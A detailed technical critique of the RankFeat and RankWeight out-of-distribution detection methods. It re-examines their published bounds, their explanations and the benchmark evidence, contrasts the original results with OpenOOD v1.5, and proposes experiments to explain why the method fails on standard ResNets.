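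For SqueezeNet, the 2022 paper claims improvements of 14.22 points in FPR95 and 7.48 points in AUROC, but no single version of RankFeat achieved both. The FPR95 improvement comes from Block 4 alone, which had an FPR95 of 51.94%, and the AUROC improvement comes from averaging two blocks. Averaging helped on the ResNetv2-101 but gave SqueezeNet a higher FPR95 than Block 4 alone. Song and colleagues note that averaging can help when the two blocks perform within 5% of each other, but a user would need OOD images to check whether they do.

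The Swin-B results use softmax as the base score, so the relevant baseline is softmax, which RankFeat improved on by 5.84 points. Its improvement over the energy score is 23 points, but most of that comes from the change of base score.

RankWeight was less reliable than RankFeat when used alone. On ViT-B/16, its average FPR95 was slightly worse than that of the unmodified network with the energy score. On SqueezeNet, it improved the average FPR95 but lowered the average AUROC from 77.11% to 75.76%. Adding it to RankFeat still improved results on all four networks, by almost 10 points on ViT-B/16.

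### The Species and CIFAR experiments

The supplement to the 2022 paper adds four OOD sets (protozoa, microorganisms, plants and mollusks) from Species, a large image collection. With the same ResNetv2-101, two-block RankFeat had an average FPR95 of 51.11%, compared with 67.02% for ReAct. ReAct was slightly better on plants, at 36.90% against 38.07%.

These images provide a partial check on the main experiment because they come from a different source. The check would be stronger if Song and colleagues had included GradNorm, which had the lowest average FPR95 of the earlier methods in the main experiment.

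Block 4 alone had the same problem on Species as on iNaturalist. Its average FPR95 was 58.12%, but its average AUROC was 74.19%, below softmax's 81.44%. On mollusks its AUROC was 59.92%, not far above chance. Averaging its logits with those from Block 3 raised the average AUROC to 88.37%, so judging by FPR95 alone would greatly understate how much Block 3 helps on Species.

Song and colleagues also took two networks trained on ImageNet-1K and trained them further on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They used fewer blocks because the images were smaller, so they applied RankFeat only to the final feature matrix. On ResNet-56, the average FPR95 was 45.28% for RankFeat and 64.50% for ReAct. On RepVGG-A0, it was 55.33% for RankFeat and 64.71% for ReAct, but their AUROCs were practically equal, at 82.82% and 82.73%. They later combined RankFeat with RankWeight, which reduced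 the FPR95 to 33.04% on ResNet-56 and 38.50% on RepVGG-A0.

The choice of OOD data makes the CIFAR-100 results harder to interpret. Song and colleagues used the same four OOD sets as for ImageNet. Those sets had been filtered to remove ImageNet's categories but not CIFAR-100's. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so some scenes in SUN and Places may not be OOD for a classifier trained on it.

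They also ran a one-class test with CIFAR-10, treating each of its ten classes in turn as ID and the other nine as OOD. The mean AUROC was 77.76% for energy, 85.82% for ReAct, 88.58% for RankFeat and 90.28% for RankFeat with RankWeight. With airplanes as the ID class, however, RankFeat had a lower AUROC than energy, 79.26% compared with 83.12%.

### Adding RankWeight to other detectors

Song and colleagues also added RankWeight to GradNorm, ReAct, ASH and VRA. ASH sets low activations to zero and rescales the rest. VRA sets low activations to zero, caps high ones and adds a constant to those in between.

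Adding RankWeight lowered the FPR95 of these four methods by 18.83 points on average. The gain over the plain energy score in the main experiment was similar, at 18 points, so RankWeight seems to help several kinds of detector by about the same amount. But VRA became slightly worse on Textures. Song and colleagues also found that removing the dominant component from more than one layer made detection worse.

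The code for RankWeight is unclear, but the listing's indexing suggests that the experiments set the whole last convolution to zero. If so, these gains would come from bypassing a layer, not from removing its dominant component. One could test this by comparing RankWeight on a single 2,048 × 512 matrix with a version that deletes the layer entirely.

### Choices made with the test data in view

RankFeat requires choosing the block, the number of components to remove and the way to combine two blocks. RankWeight requires choosing a layer, and Swin-B required a different base score. The published comparisons of blocks and components use the same four OOD sets as the main results, and the initial observation about singular values also came from those sets.

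Song and colleagues list not needing a validation set as an advantage of RankFeat, and they don't describe any separate OOD images for making these design choices. So it is unclear whether they tuned the design on the test sets, or whether someone without the test images would have chosen the same design.

RankFeat's lead over GradNorm depended on how many components it removed, but not on which of the later blocks it used. With Block 3 alone, its average FPR95 was 45.80%, still better than GradNorm's. Removing two components from Block 4 instead of one would have put RankFeat behind both GradNorm and ReAct on FPR95.

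The tables also give each result as a single value, without error bars. The large differences on the ResNetv2-101 are unlikely to come from chance variation in the test images, since the same ranking holds on several datasets. But the 1.16-point lead over ODIN on ViT-B/16 could easily disappear if the same network were trained again.

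## Why would removing the largest component separate the two kinds of input?

Song and colleagues explain RankFeat with an upper bound on its score. Removing the dominant component lowers this bound more for OOD images than for ID images, because OOD images tend to have a larger $s_1$. This doesn't explain the separation, because if the other singular values are about the same, both kinds of image have about the same bound after the removal. The difference in scores must then come from the patterns that remain and from how the rest of the network weighs them.

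The bound and its proof come from Song and colleagues. The correction to the bound, the worked examples and the analysis of constant position patterns below do not appear in their papers.

### Why OOD images might have a larger $s_1$

Song and colleagues conjecture that a trained network has learned many features that respond to ID images, so an ID image activates many components and the squared magnitude of its features spreads over many singular values. An unfamiliar image would activate fewer components, leaving a larger share for the first singular value. This is consistent with the larger average shares for OOD images and with the finding that the gap in $s_1$ grows during training.

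They call this share the "explained variance", a term from principal component analysis. Principal component analysis subtracts averages first, but their formula does not, so a large share may just mean that activations are high overall. In the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), for example, every entry of the dominant component equals the matrix's average.

The conjecture also doesn't fully explain the observation. If magnitude moved from the other components into the first for OOD images, their other singular values should be smaller than those of ID images. Song and colleagues found them to be about the same, so the features of OOD images must have more magnitude in total.

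In 2023, Song and colleagues added two theoretical references. Huh and colleagues argued that large networks are biased towards low-rank representations, and Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation leads to low-rank features. As Song and colleagues describe them, neither result explains why OOD features should have lower rank than ID features.

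### The bound, step by step

The derivation assumes that average pooling and a linear head directly follow the removal. Let $\lVert y \rVert_\infty$ be the largest absolute value in a vector $y$. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log Q$, so the RankFeat score $S'$ satisfies

$$S' \le \lVert y' \rVert_\infty + \log Q.$$

The logits after removal are the earlier sum without its first term:

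$$y' = b + \sum_{i \ge 2} s_i\,(v_i^T m)\,W u_i.$$

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, which gives

$$\lVert y' \rVert_\infty \le \lVert b \rVert_\infty + \sum_{i \ge 2} s_i\,|v_i^T m|\,\lVert W u_i \rVert_\infty.$$

No entry of the unit vector $u_i$ is larger than 1 in absolute value. Hence $\lVert W u_i \rVert_\infty$ is at most $\lVert W \rVert_\infty$, which for a matrix means the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Only $|v_i^T m|$, the average of a position pattern, remains. Song and colleagues replace it with $1/HW$ and obtain

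$$S' < \frac{1}{HW}\Big(\sum_i s_i - s_1\Big)\lVert W \rVert_\infty + \lVert b \rVert_\infty + \log Q.$$

The factor $1/HW$ is too small. The pooling vector $m$ has $HW$ entries of $1/HW$, so its length is $1/\sqrt{HW}$. Its product with a unit vector can be as large as that length, and is when the unit vector is constant over all positions. The general bound is therefore

$$S' \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}}\Big(\sum_i s_i - s_1\Big)\lVert W \rVert_\infty + \lVert b \rVert_\infty + \log Q.$$

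On a 15 × 15 grid, the factor is 1/15 instead of 1/225. Song and colleagues introduce the error when they replace $W u_i v_i^T m$ with $Wm$. The product $Wm$ is defined only if the layer has as many channels as positions.

A small example breaks the published version. Take two channels, five positions and a head without biases that uses each pooled channel as one logit:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 4 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

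The singular values are 12 and 8. Removing the first component leaves pooled channels of 0 and 3.2, which give a score of 3.24. The published bound is 8/5 + 0.69 = 2.29, which is below that score. The corrected bound is 8/√5 + 0.69 = 4.27.

The correction doesn't affect the qualitative claim. Removing a larger $s_1$ still lowers the bound by more.

### Equal bounds after removal

Song and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RankFeat would "amplify the upper bound gap between ID and OOD data", but their observation that OOD images have a larger $s_1$ implies that the gap shrinks. Before removal, the larger $s_1$ gives the OOD image a higher upper bound. If the other singular values match, removing $s_1$ makes the two bounds equal.

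The earlier three-channel head shows this, with the same ID features as before and new OOD features:

$$X_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_{\text{OOD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Input | Bound before | Bound after | Score before | Score after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8.20 | 4.73 | 2.03 | 1.31 | A, then A |
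| OOD | 11.66 | 4.73 | 2.53 | 1.31 | A, then B |

The removal changes the OOD prediction from A to B but not the ID prediction, as Song and colleagues observed for most images. But both inputs get the same score, because their logits are the same two numbers in a different order. RankFeat therefore cannot detect this OOD input, although a detector that checked for changed predictions would.

Before the largest component was removed, ID images usually scored higher than OOD images, even though their $s_1$, and so their bound, tended to be smaller. The plain energy score had an average AUROC of 82.74% in the main experiment. Making the bounds equal could still have helped if OOD images had started with higher scores, but this was mostly not the case.

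Lowering the upper bound on the score doesn't guarantee a lower score. Suppose the head gave channel 1 a weight of −1 for both classes, instead of 1 for A and 0 for B. Removing the 6 would then raise both logits, and the energy score, by 2. Removing a larger $s_1$ would raise them by more.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a way to understand OOD methods and not a strict guarantee of the score. They also use it to explain why scores fall into a narrower range after the largest component is removed. This explanation is reasonable, since that component contributes heavily to the logits, but the scores of the two kinds of input can overlap either more or less when the range narrows.

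The bounds for RankWeight have a similar problem. Song and colleagues show that removing the dominant component of the weights multiplies the bound's singular-value term by $\tilde{s}_2/\tilde{s}_1$, the ratio of the two largest singular values of the weight matrix. This ratio is the same for every image, so it cannot change which image has the higher bound.

### What the remaining patterns contribute

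Two images with the same singular values can still get different scores if the head weights their channel patterns differently. Suppose the three-channel example has a fourth channel that the head ignores, and the OOD input's component with singular value 2.5 lies in that channel. The OOD input's singular values are now 6, 2.5 and 1, so removing the largest leaves 2.5 and 1, the same as for the ID input. But its logits are 0 and 0.33, which give a score of 0.87, compared with 1.31 for the ID input, so a threshold of 1.1 would reject the OOD input.

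Position patterns can have the same effect, because a component whose pattern averages to zero contributes nothing after pooling.

This suggests a more plausible account of RankFeat. Training adjusts the head and the features together, so the smaller components of an ID image probably still support its class. An OOD image may have smaller components that are just as strong but point in directions the head hardly uses. Most ID predictions stay the same after the removal, which fits this account but doesn't test it directly.

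Another possibility is that the smaller singular values might differ between ID and OOD images. Song and colleagues plotted only the five largest, while a Block 4 matrix in their main experiment has up to 225, and the sum of the smaller ones could be considerable.

### When the dominant pattern is constant over positions

The position patterns also cause the failure case mentioned earlier. If $v_1$ is constant over all positions and pooling directly follows the removal, the pooled remainder is zero, so every input gets the same score, $\log \sum_k \exp(b_k)$.

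RankFeat then deletes everything the head would have used. With a constant $v_1$, the pooled vector is

$$Xm = \frac{s_1}{\sqrt{HW}}\,u_1,$$

so the dominant component alone produces the original logits.

Real patterns won't be exactly constant. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between $v_1$ and a constant pattern, so that $a = 1$ means constant. The squared averages $(v_i^T m)^2$ add up to at most $1/HW$, and $v_1$ accounts for $a^2/HW$ of that. No remaining singular value is larger than $s_2$, which gives

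$$\lVert X'm \rVert \le s_2 \sqrt{\frac{1-a^2}{HW}}.$$

The original pooled vector has a length of at least $a s_1/\sqrt{HW}$. So if $a = 0.99$ and $s_2$ is half of $s_1$, removing the largest component leaves at most about 7% of the pooled vector's length.

$v_1$ tends to be closer to this case when the features are non-negative. It is the unit vector $v$ that makes $Xv$ longest. If $X$ has no negative entries, flipping the sign of the negative entries of $v$ never makes $Xv$ shorter, so some choice of $v_1$ has no negative entries. It can still be uneven, for example if only one corner of the image activates the network, but a high average level of activation makes it nearly constant. For the earlier 2,048 × 49 random matrix with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, $a$ is about 0.9998, and RankFeat leaves less than half a percent of the pooled vector's length.

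A small remainder can still be useful, because FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how scores rank the inputs. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Song and colleagues applied RankFeat directly before pooling in ResNet-56 and RepVGG-A0, whose standard versions have a ReLU just before that point. RankFeat still beat the energy score on all four OOD sets with both networks, so $v_1$ cannot have been exactly constant for all images.

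The size of the small remainder may reflect how much an image varies from place to place. A texture often looks similar across the whole image, which should make $v_1$ nearly constant and the remainder small. An image with one object in the middle should leave a larger remainder. If small remainders usually lead to low scores, RankFeat should help most on Textures, and in those experiments it did. On ResNet-56, it reduced FPR95 on Textures from 90.39% with the energy score to 30.89%, a drop of 59.5 points, compared with drops of between 23 and 33 points on the other three sets. On RepVGG-A0, FPR95 fell by about 32 points on Textures and by between 2 and 16 on the others. This evidence is only indirect, and a detector that worked this way would also tend to reject ID images that look uniform.

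### How a ReLU before pooling changes the result

The failure case depends on what lies between the removal and the pooling. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has a constant $v_1$, and removing its dominant component leaves

$$X' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pooling this directly gives (0, 0). A ReLU would first replace each −1 with 0, and pooling would then give (0.5, 0.5). If each pooled channel is one logit, the ReLU raises the score from 0.69 to 1.19.

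With a ReLU, the score can differ between inputs. A matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 5) also has a constant $v_1$, so without a ReLU it gets the same score as the first matrix. With the ReLU, its pooled channels are (1, 1) and its score is 1.69.

The ReLU makes the head's input depend on how much each channel varies over positions. If a channel of the remainder averages to zero, its average after a ReLU is half its average absolute value. *Catalyst* (2026) provides separate evidence that this kind of information is useful. It uses each channel's mean, standard deviation and maximum from just before the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, and criticises detectors based only on logits for discarding such statistics.

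In a standard ResNet-50, the ReLU at the end of Block 4 does not help because RankFeat on Block 4 removes the largest component after it. The features are non-negative before the removal, and the remainder goes straight to average pooling. RankFeat on Block 3 avoids this problem because all of Block 4 comes after the removal. However, the two-block version averages the logits from both blocks, so half of the average would still come from the weak Block 4 remainder.

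The BiT ResNetv2-101 in the main experiment orders its final operations differently. Its Block 4 ends with a sum, followed by group normalisation, a ReLU and pooling. The detectors' code passes the altered Block 4 features through a step called `before_head`, where these operations belong, and then to the classifier. The main results therefore come from a network without the direct failure case. SqueezeNet also has a convolution and a ReLU between its last feature block and pooling.

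Group normalisation splits the 2,048 channels into 32 groups. Within each group, it subtracts the average over all channels and positions and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. Multiplying the whole remainder by 10 would therefore leave the logits practically unchanged, even though multiplying every singular value by 10 multiplies the bound's main term by 10. So on this network, the overall size of the Block 4 remainder cannot be what separates ID from OOD images.

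A raised average level can't explain the separation there either. If the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) formed one group, normalisation would turn it into the remainder above whether or not RankFeat was applied first, so the score would be the same. RankFeat changes the Block 4 score only if the dominant component varies within a group.

pytorch-ood users split the network themselves, so they can create the failure case by accident. A WideResNet normally has a normalisation step and a ReLU after its last block. The library's *CIFAR 10 Cached Baseline* applies RankFeat to the output of `features_before_pool` and continues with `forward_from_before_pool`. Judging by these names, it removes the largest component after the ReLU and immediately before pooling. Splitting the network before the final normalisation and ReLU would be closer to the original experiment.

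### Are OOD remainders closer to noise?

Song and colleagues give a second explanation, based on the Marchenko-Pastur law for the eigenvalues of pure noise. They sampled 1,000 ID and OOD feature matrices, fitted the law to their eigenvalues, and measured the KL divergence between the actual and fitted distributions. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In 2023, they added the same measurement for RankWeight.

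| Features | Block 4, ID | Block 4, OOD | Block 3, ID | Block 3, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.36 | 18.24 | 11.27 | 11.18 |
| After RankFeat | 17.07 | 15.79 | 9.84 | 8.71 |
| After RankWeight | 15.34 | 13.98 | 8.52 | 6.79 |

In Block 4, RankFeat reduced the divergence by 1.29 for ID features and by 2.45 for OOD features. Song and colleagues conclude that OOD features become more like random matrices and are probably less informative than ID features.

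The law assumes entries with a mean of zero. Song and colleagues describe the features as non-negative elsewhere in the paper, which would rule out a zero mean, and no step in the ResNetv2 centres the Block 4 output before RankFeat uses it. Removing the dominant component from a matrix of pure noise with a mean above zero would also bring the matrix closer to the law, because that component is mostly the mean. The larger drop for OOD images could therefore reflect a larger mean instead of a less informative remainder.

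The published histograms raise another doubt. Song and colleagues report that after removal, the lowest bin shrinks and the middle bins grow, and that both changes are larger for OOD features. But removal only changes the largest eigenvalue to zero, so with fixed bins the lowest bin could not shrink. The bins probably covered a narrower range after removal. If so, at least part of the drop in divergence reflects how large $s_1$ was.

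The divergences also depend on how one computes them. The fitted law has zero density outside its edges, so the divergence from the data to the law is infinite if even one eigenvalue falls outside them. Getting a finite value requires some adjustment, such as setting a small minimum density, and Song and colleagues do not describe one. Even at a divergence of 15.79, the OOD features are still very far from the noise distribution.

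Finally, a larger divergence between ID and OOD features doesn't necessarily mean better detection. In Block 4, the divergence was 1.28 after RankFeat and 1.36 after RankWeight, but RankWeight alone accepted 52.95% of OOD images, compared with 39.69% for RankFeat on Block 4.

### The claimed link to ReAct

ReAct caps each pooled activation at a value $\tau$, which Song and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of ID activations. Capping is the same as subtracting the excess, so both methods subtract something from the pooled vector $Xm$:

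$$\text{ReAct: } Xm - \max(Xm - \tau, 0), \qquad \text{RankFeat: } Xm - s_1 u_1 (v_1^T m).$$

Song and colleagues also derive an upper bound for ReAct. Like the bound for RankFeat, it contains the sum of all singular values minus a term that depends on $s_1$. They conclude that both methods work by reducing the effect of $s_1$, though ReAct does so indirectly.

The derivation wrongly subtracts the size of the excess's contribution from the size of the original logits. The size of a difference can be as large as the sum of the two sizes, so an upper bound has to add them. For example, suppose a single class has weights −1 and 2, the pooled channels are 5 and 3, and the cap is 3. Capping lowers the first channel to 3 and raises the logit from 1 to 3, but subtracting the sizes would give an upper bound of 1 − 2 = −1.

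The derivation also requires non-negative features, which the Block 4 output of a ResNetv2 need not be.

RankFeat and ReAct are loosely similar, since both are meant to remove activation that inflates OOD scores. A few very high activations could both raise $s_1$ and exceed ReAct's cap. But ReAct leaves an image's features unchanged if no channel exceeds the cap, while RankFeat always removes the largest component. If $v_1$ is constant, RankFeat removes the entire pooled vector, while ReAct removes only the excess over the cap.

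### Feature norm as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation would be that RankFeat responds to the overall size of the features. The squared norm of a feature matrix (the sum of its squared entries) equals the sum of its squared singular values. If OOD and ImageNet images differ only in $s_1$, the average shares from Song and colleagues imply that OOD images have larger norms, by about 5% for Places and 11% for Textures.

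Research on feature norms often reports the opposite. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that training forces a network to produce large norms for in-distribution (ID) images, so OOD images often have smaller ones. It uses the norm of one block's feature map as the detection score. It creates artificial OOD images from ID images and picks the block with the largest ratio of ID norm to artificial OOD norm. It also acknowledges that OOD images can sometimes activate a network's filters strongly.

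The two findings may apply to different networks. In a ResNet-50, larger features before the head generally produce larger logits, so training would tend to increase them for ID images. In the BiT network, group normalisation cancels the overall scale of the Block 4 output, so increasing that scale does not affect the classifier. This removes the usual reason to expect OOD images to have a smaller norm there, though it gives no reason to expect a larger one.

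The effect of the norm also depends on the detector. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds a strong correlation between feature norm and the Mahalanobis score on SwinV2, a vision transformer. Scaling the OOD features down to about half their norm made the detector classify all of them as ID. The same change would have made them easier to reject for a detector that treats small norms as a sign of OOD inputs. Normalising the features reduced the score's dependence on the norm and greatly improved detection.

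Feature norm remains a plausible explanation for RankFeat's separation on networks that don't normalise the features after the removal. If OOD images have smaller features overall, their remainders will also be smaller and will tend to score lower, even if their $s_1$ is no larger than that of ID images. RankFeat could therefore work for a reason unrelated to the observation that inspired it.

Two experiments would help to settle this. The first would rescale every remainder to the same norm before it enters the head. If detection barely changes, norm is not the cause. The second would keep each image's channel and position patterns but give all images the same remaining singular values, so any separation that remained would have to come from the patterns.

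## Do independent benchmarks confirm RankFeat?

Independent benchmarks do not confirm RankFeat on ordinary ResNets. In OpenOOD v1.5, RankFeat had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score in all eight comparisons, and on ImageNet-1K it was barely better than guessing. This is probably mainly because these networks process the features differently after the point where RankFeat alters them, although a coding error is possible.

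### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods, 20 of them post hoc, on four benchmarks. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K). For ImageNet-1K, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50 from the torchvision library, so those results have no error bars.

The two benchmarks use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, respectively, as ID data. In each, the near-OOD sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs. Both have the same far-OOD sets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Song and colleagues don't mention doing this for their own CIFAR-100 tests.

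Both ImageNet benchmarks use SSB-hard and NINCO as near sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is a varied set of photographs.

Many detectors have settings, such as the cap in ReAct. OpenOOD tries several values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation images, whose OOD classes don't occur in the test sets. For ImageNet-1K, the validation set has 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images from OpenImage-O. This is stricter than choosing settings on the test images, but it hardly affects RankFeat or the energy score. Both have almost nothing to tune, so tuning can't explain the difference between them.

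### RankFeat's scores

The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three networks where available. These figures are comparable with the AUROCs in the original papers, even though OpenOOD treats OOD inputs as the positive class.

| ID data | Near-OOD, RankFeat | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, RankFeat | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.46 ± 2.52 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 75.87 ± 5.06 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
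| CIFAR-100 | 61.88 ± 1.28 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 67.10 ± 1.42 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| ImageNet-200 | 56.92 ± 1.59 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 38.22 ± 3.85 | 90.86 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet-1K | 50.99 | 75.89 | 53.93 | 89.47 |

The smallest gap is 8 percentage points and the largest is almost 53. On the far-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, RankFeat ranked last among the 19 post hoc methods that had results, more than 13 points behind the next worst.

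The 38.22% on ImageNet-200 is well below chance, which means that far-OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. RankFeat did much worse on that benchmark's far sets than on its near sets, while every other post hoc method did better on the far sets.

RankFeat also varied more between training runs than the energy score did, although both used the same networks. On the near sets of ImageNet-200, its standard deviation was about 30 times as large. What RankFeat measures on these networks seems to depend heavily on random differences between training runs.

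### Counting the evidence once

Later papers that reuse results from this evaluation can look like independent evaluations. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) compare a new method with 34 others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. In a table caption in the supplement to the conference version, *RankOOD* (2026), they attribute missing entries to results missing from OpenOOD, which suggests that they copied the baseline figures from OpenOOD and did not rerun the detectors. If so, any RankFeat figures among them come from Zhang and colleagues.

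Comparing the decimals is a quick way to check whether a result was copied. Three newly trained networks would almost certainly not give 38.22 ± 3.85 again, so a paper that reports exactly those numbers has copied them.

The independent evidence in OpenOOD therefore comes from running one implementation of RankFeat on ten networks. That is enough networks to rule out an unlucky training run, but a mistake in the code could affect all ten results.

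### How the conditions differed

The ImageNet-1K benchmark is the closest match to the original main experiment, and even there most of the conditions differ.

| Condition | Original main experiment | OpenOOD v1.5, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BiT ResNetv2-101 | torchvision ResNet-50 |
| Between Block 4 and pooling | Group normalisation and ReLU | Nothing |
| Image size | 480 × 480 | 224 × 224 |
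| Block 4 feature matrix | 2,048 × 225 | 2,048 × 49 |
| OOD sets | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-hard, NINCO; iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| Energy AUROC | 82.74 | 75.89 near, 89.47 far |
| RankFeat AUROC | 87.84 (Block 4), 92.15 (both blocks) | 50.99 near, 53.93 far |

Zhang and colleagues don't state in their paper which block they applied RankFeat to. Among ready-made versions, the detectors library averages the logits from two blocks, while pytorch-ood alters a single layer that the user picks.

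### Test images and image size

The choice of OOD images explains little of the gap. The energy score did better on OpenOOD's far sets than in the original experiment, so those sets can't be especially hard. Two of the three far sets, iNaturalist and Textures, were also in the original experiment. If RankFeat's AUROC on OpenImage-O was 50%, it must have averaged about 56% on the other two. In the original experiment, its AUROC on iNaturalist was 81.49% with Block 4 and 91.91% with both blocks.

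Image size could matter more. At 224 × 224 pixels, the Block 4 matrix has at most 49 components instead of 225, so removing one may take away more of what distinguishes images. But RankFeat still beat the energy score on 32 × 32 images in the CIFAR-100 tests by Song and colleagues, so small images alone don't make it fail.

### No ReLU after the removal

The most plausible cause is that RankFeat deletes most of what the head would use. This happens when $v_1$ is nearly constant and pooling directly follows the removal, as it does in a standard ResNet-50 or ResNet-18.

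That signal is clearly informative on these networks, since the energy score relies on it and reaches 89.47% on the far sets of ImageNet-1K. The direct failure case does not occur on the BiT network.

This account explains why the useful signal disappears, but not why the AUROC on ImageNet-200 falls below 50%. If $v_1$ were exactly constant, all images would get the same score and the AUROC would be 50%. The measured 38.22% means that the remainders still carry information, but the score ranks images the wrong way round.

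The other problem is that Song and colleagues also removed the component directly before pooling in their CIFAR-100 tests, and RankFeat worked. Its average AUROC was 87.43% on ResNet-56 and 82.82% on RepVGG-A0, compared with 67.10% for OpenOOD's ResNet-18 on the far sets.

The energy score was much weaker on Song and colleagues' networks, though. Its average AUROC was 63.37% on ResNet-56 and 73.42% on RepVGG-A0, compared with 79.77% on OpenOOD's ResNet-18. On ResNet-56 with SUN as the out-of-distribution dataset, it was 49.33%, no better than chance. Song and colleagues had pretrained their networks on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, whereas Zhang and colleagues used their standard training.

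So RankFeat may improve detection when the dominant component carries little useful information, and worsen it when the energy score already works well. This would fit both sets of CIFAR-100 results, but it is a guess based on three networks, and the OOD sets differed.

The performance of other detectors also depends on the network. GradNorm was the best earlier method in the original main experiment, but on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark its AUROC was only 54.90% on the near sets and 57.55% on the far sets.

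### Block 3 and batch normalisation

If OpenOOD used the two-block version of RankFeat, the missing ReLU can't be the whole explanation. With a Block 4 remainder that barely changes the logits, the ranking would depend mostly on Block 3, which alone had an AUROC of 90.80% in the original experiment. Block 3 must then have failed on OpenOOD's networks as well.

Normalisation may be the reason. The BiT network uses group normalisation, which computes its averages from the image being processed. If RankFeat shifts the features, the next normalisation step shifts them back to their usual range. A ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which at test time subtracts averages stored during training. Removing the dominant component from the Block 3 output makes some non-negative features negative, and the stored averages no longer fit. Block 4 then receives inputs unlike any it received in training,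 for both ID and OOD images.

SqueezeNet is a counterexample to any strict version of this idea. Its standard design has no normalisation layers, yet Song and colleagues found that RankFeat beat the energy score on it as well.

### Could it be a coding error?

Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives one direct reason to suspect an error. They write that RankFeat transforms feature matrices so that "their rank is 1", but RankFeat does the reverse, subtracting the rank-1 component with the largest singular value and keeping the rest.

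Judging by the scores, this seems to be only a slip in the description. If the code had kept the dominant component of the Block 4 features and discarded the rest, the logits on a ResNet-50 would hardly have changed, and the AUROC should have been close to the energy score's 89.47%, but it was 53.93%. Even on the BiT network, keeping only the dominant component gave 86.30%.

A reversed sign doesn't explain these results either. Reversing the scores would raise the far-OOD result on ImageNet-200 from 38.22% to 61.78%, but lower the near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 from 79.46% to 20.54%.

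Subtler errors are harder to exclude. For example, PyTorch has two SVD functions, and one returns the matrix of position patterns while the other returns its transpose. That matrix is square in these networks, so code written for one function would run on the other's output without raising an error, but it would subtract the wrong component.

A torchvision ResNet-50 has no equivalent of the `before_head` step in the code that `detectors` reproduces, so even a careful programmer would have had to change something. The natural adaptation goes straight to pooling, and RankFeat could then fail even though the code is correct.

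### The experiment that would decide

The simplest test is to run OpenOOD's RankFeat code on the BiT ResNetv2-101 with 480 × 480 images, on ImageNet and iNaturalist. If the AUROC is near the original 81.49% or 91.91%, depending on the version, the code is correct and the difference comes from the network or the image size, but if it is near 50%, the code is wrong.

If the code is sound, the next step is to return to the ResNet-50 and remove the component just before the final ReLU of Block 4 instead of just after it. A large recovery would mean that the missing ReLU was the cause. Running this at both image sizes and reporting Blocks 3 and 4 separately would test the other explanations with little extra work. Recording how close $v_1$ is to a constant pattern for each image would also help, since the failure case implies a definite prediction about that.

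Until someone does this, it makes sense to test RankFeat before using it on a standard ResNet. The original results may well be right for the networks tested, but many users start from a torchvision ResNet-50.

### Which post hoc detectors lead now

No method wins everywhere. These are the highest post hoc AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for each benchmark.

| ID data | Best on near-OOD | Best on far-OOD |
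|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KNN, 90.64 | ViM, 93.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit, 81.05 | RMDS, 82.92 |
| ImageNet-200 | Temperature scaling, 83.69 | ASH, 93.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH, 78.17 | ASH, 95.74 |

KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features. ViM combines the logits with the size of a feature residual, RMDS refines the Mahalanobis method, and temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Some very simple scores are hard to beat on the near sets. One is the maximum logit, and the energy score is within 0.14 points of it on CIFAR-100.

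ASH leads on ImageNet-1K only with the ResNet-50. On two vision transformers, ASH and ReAct did significantly worse than on the ResNet, while RMDS did much better. Results also depend on how the classifier was trained. With AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted images, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best in the study.

Newer papers report more consistent results. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a piecewise linear function that reshapes each activation before scoring. They report that it was the only one of 21 methods to finish in the top three on every dataset and network they tried. The method has not yet had the kind of independent test that RankFeat failed.

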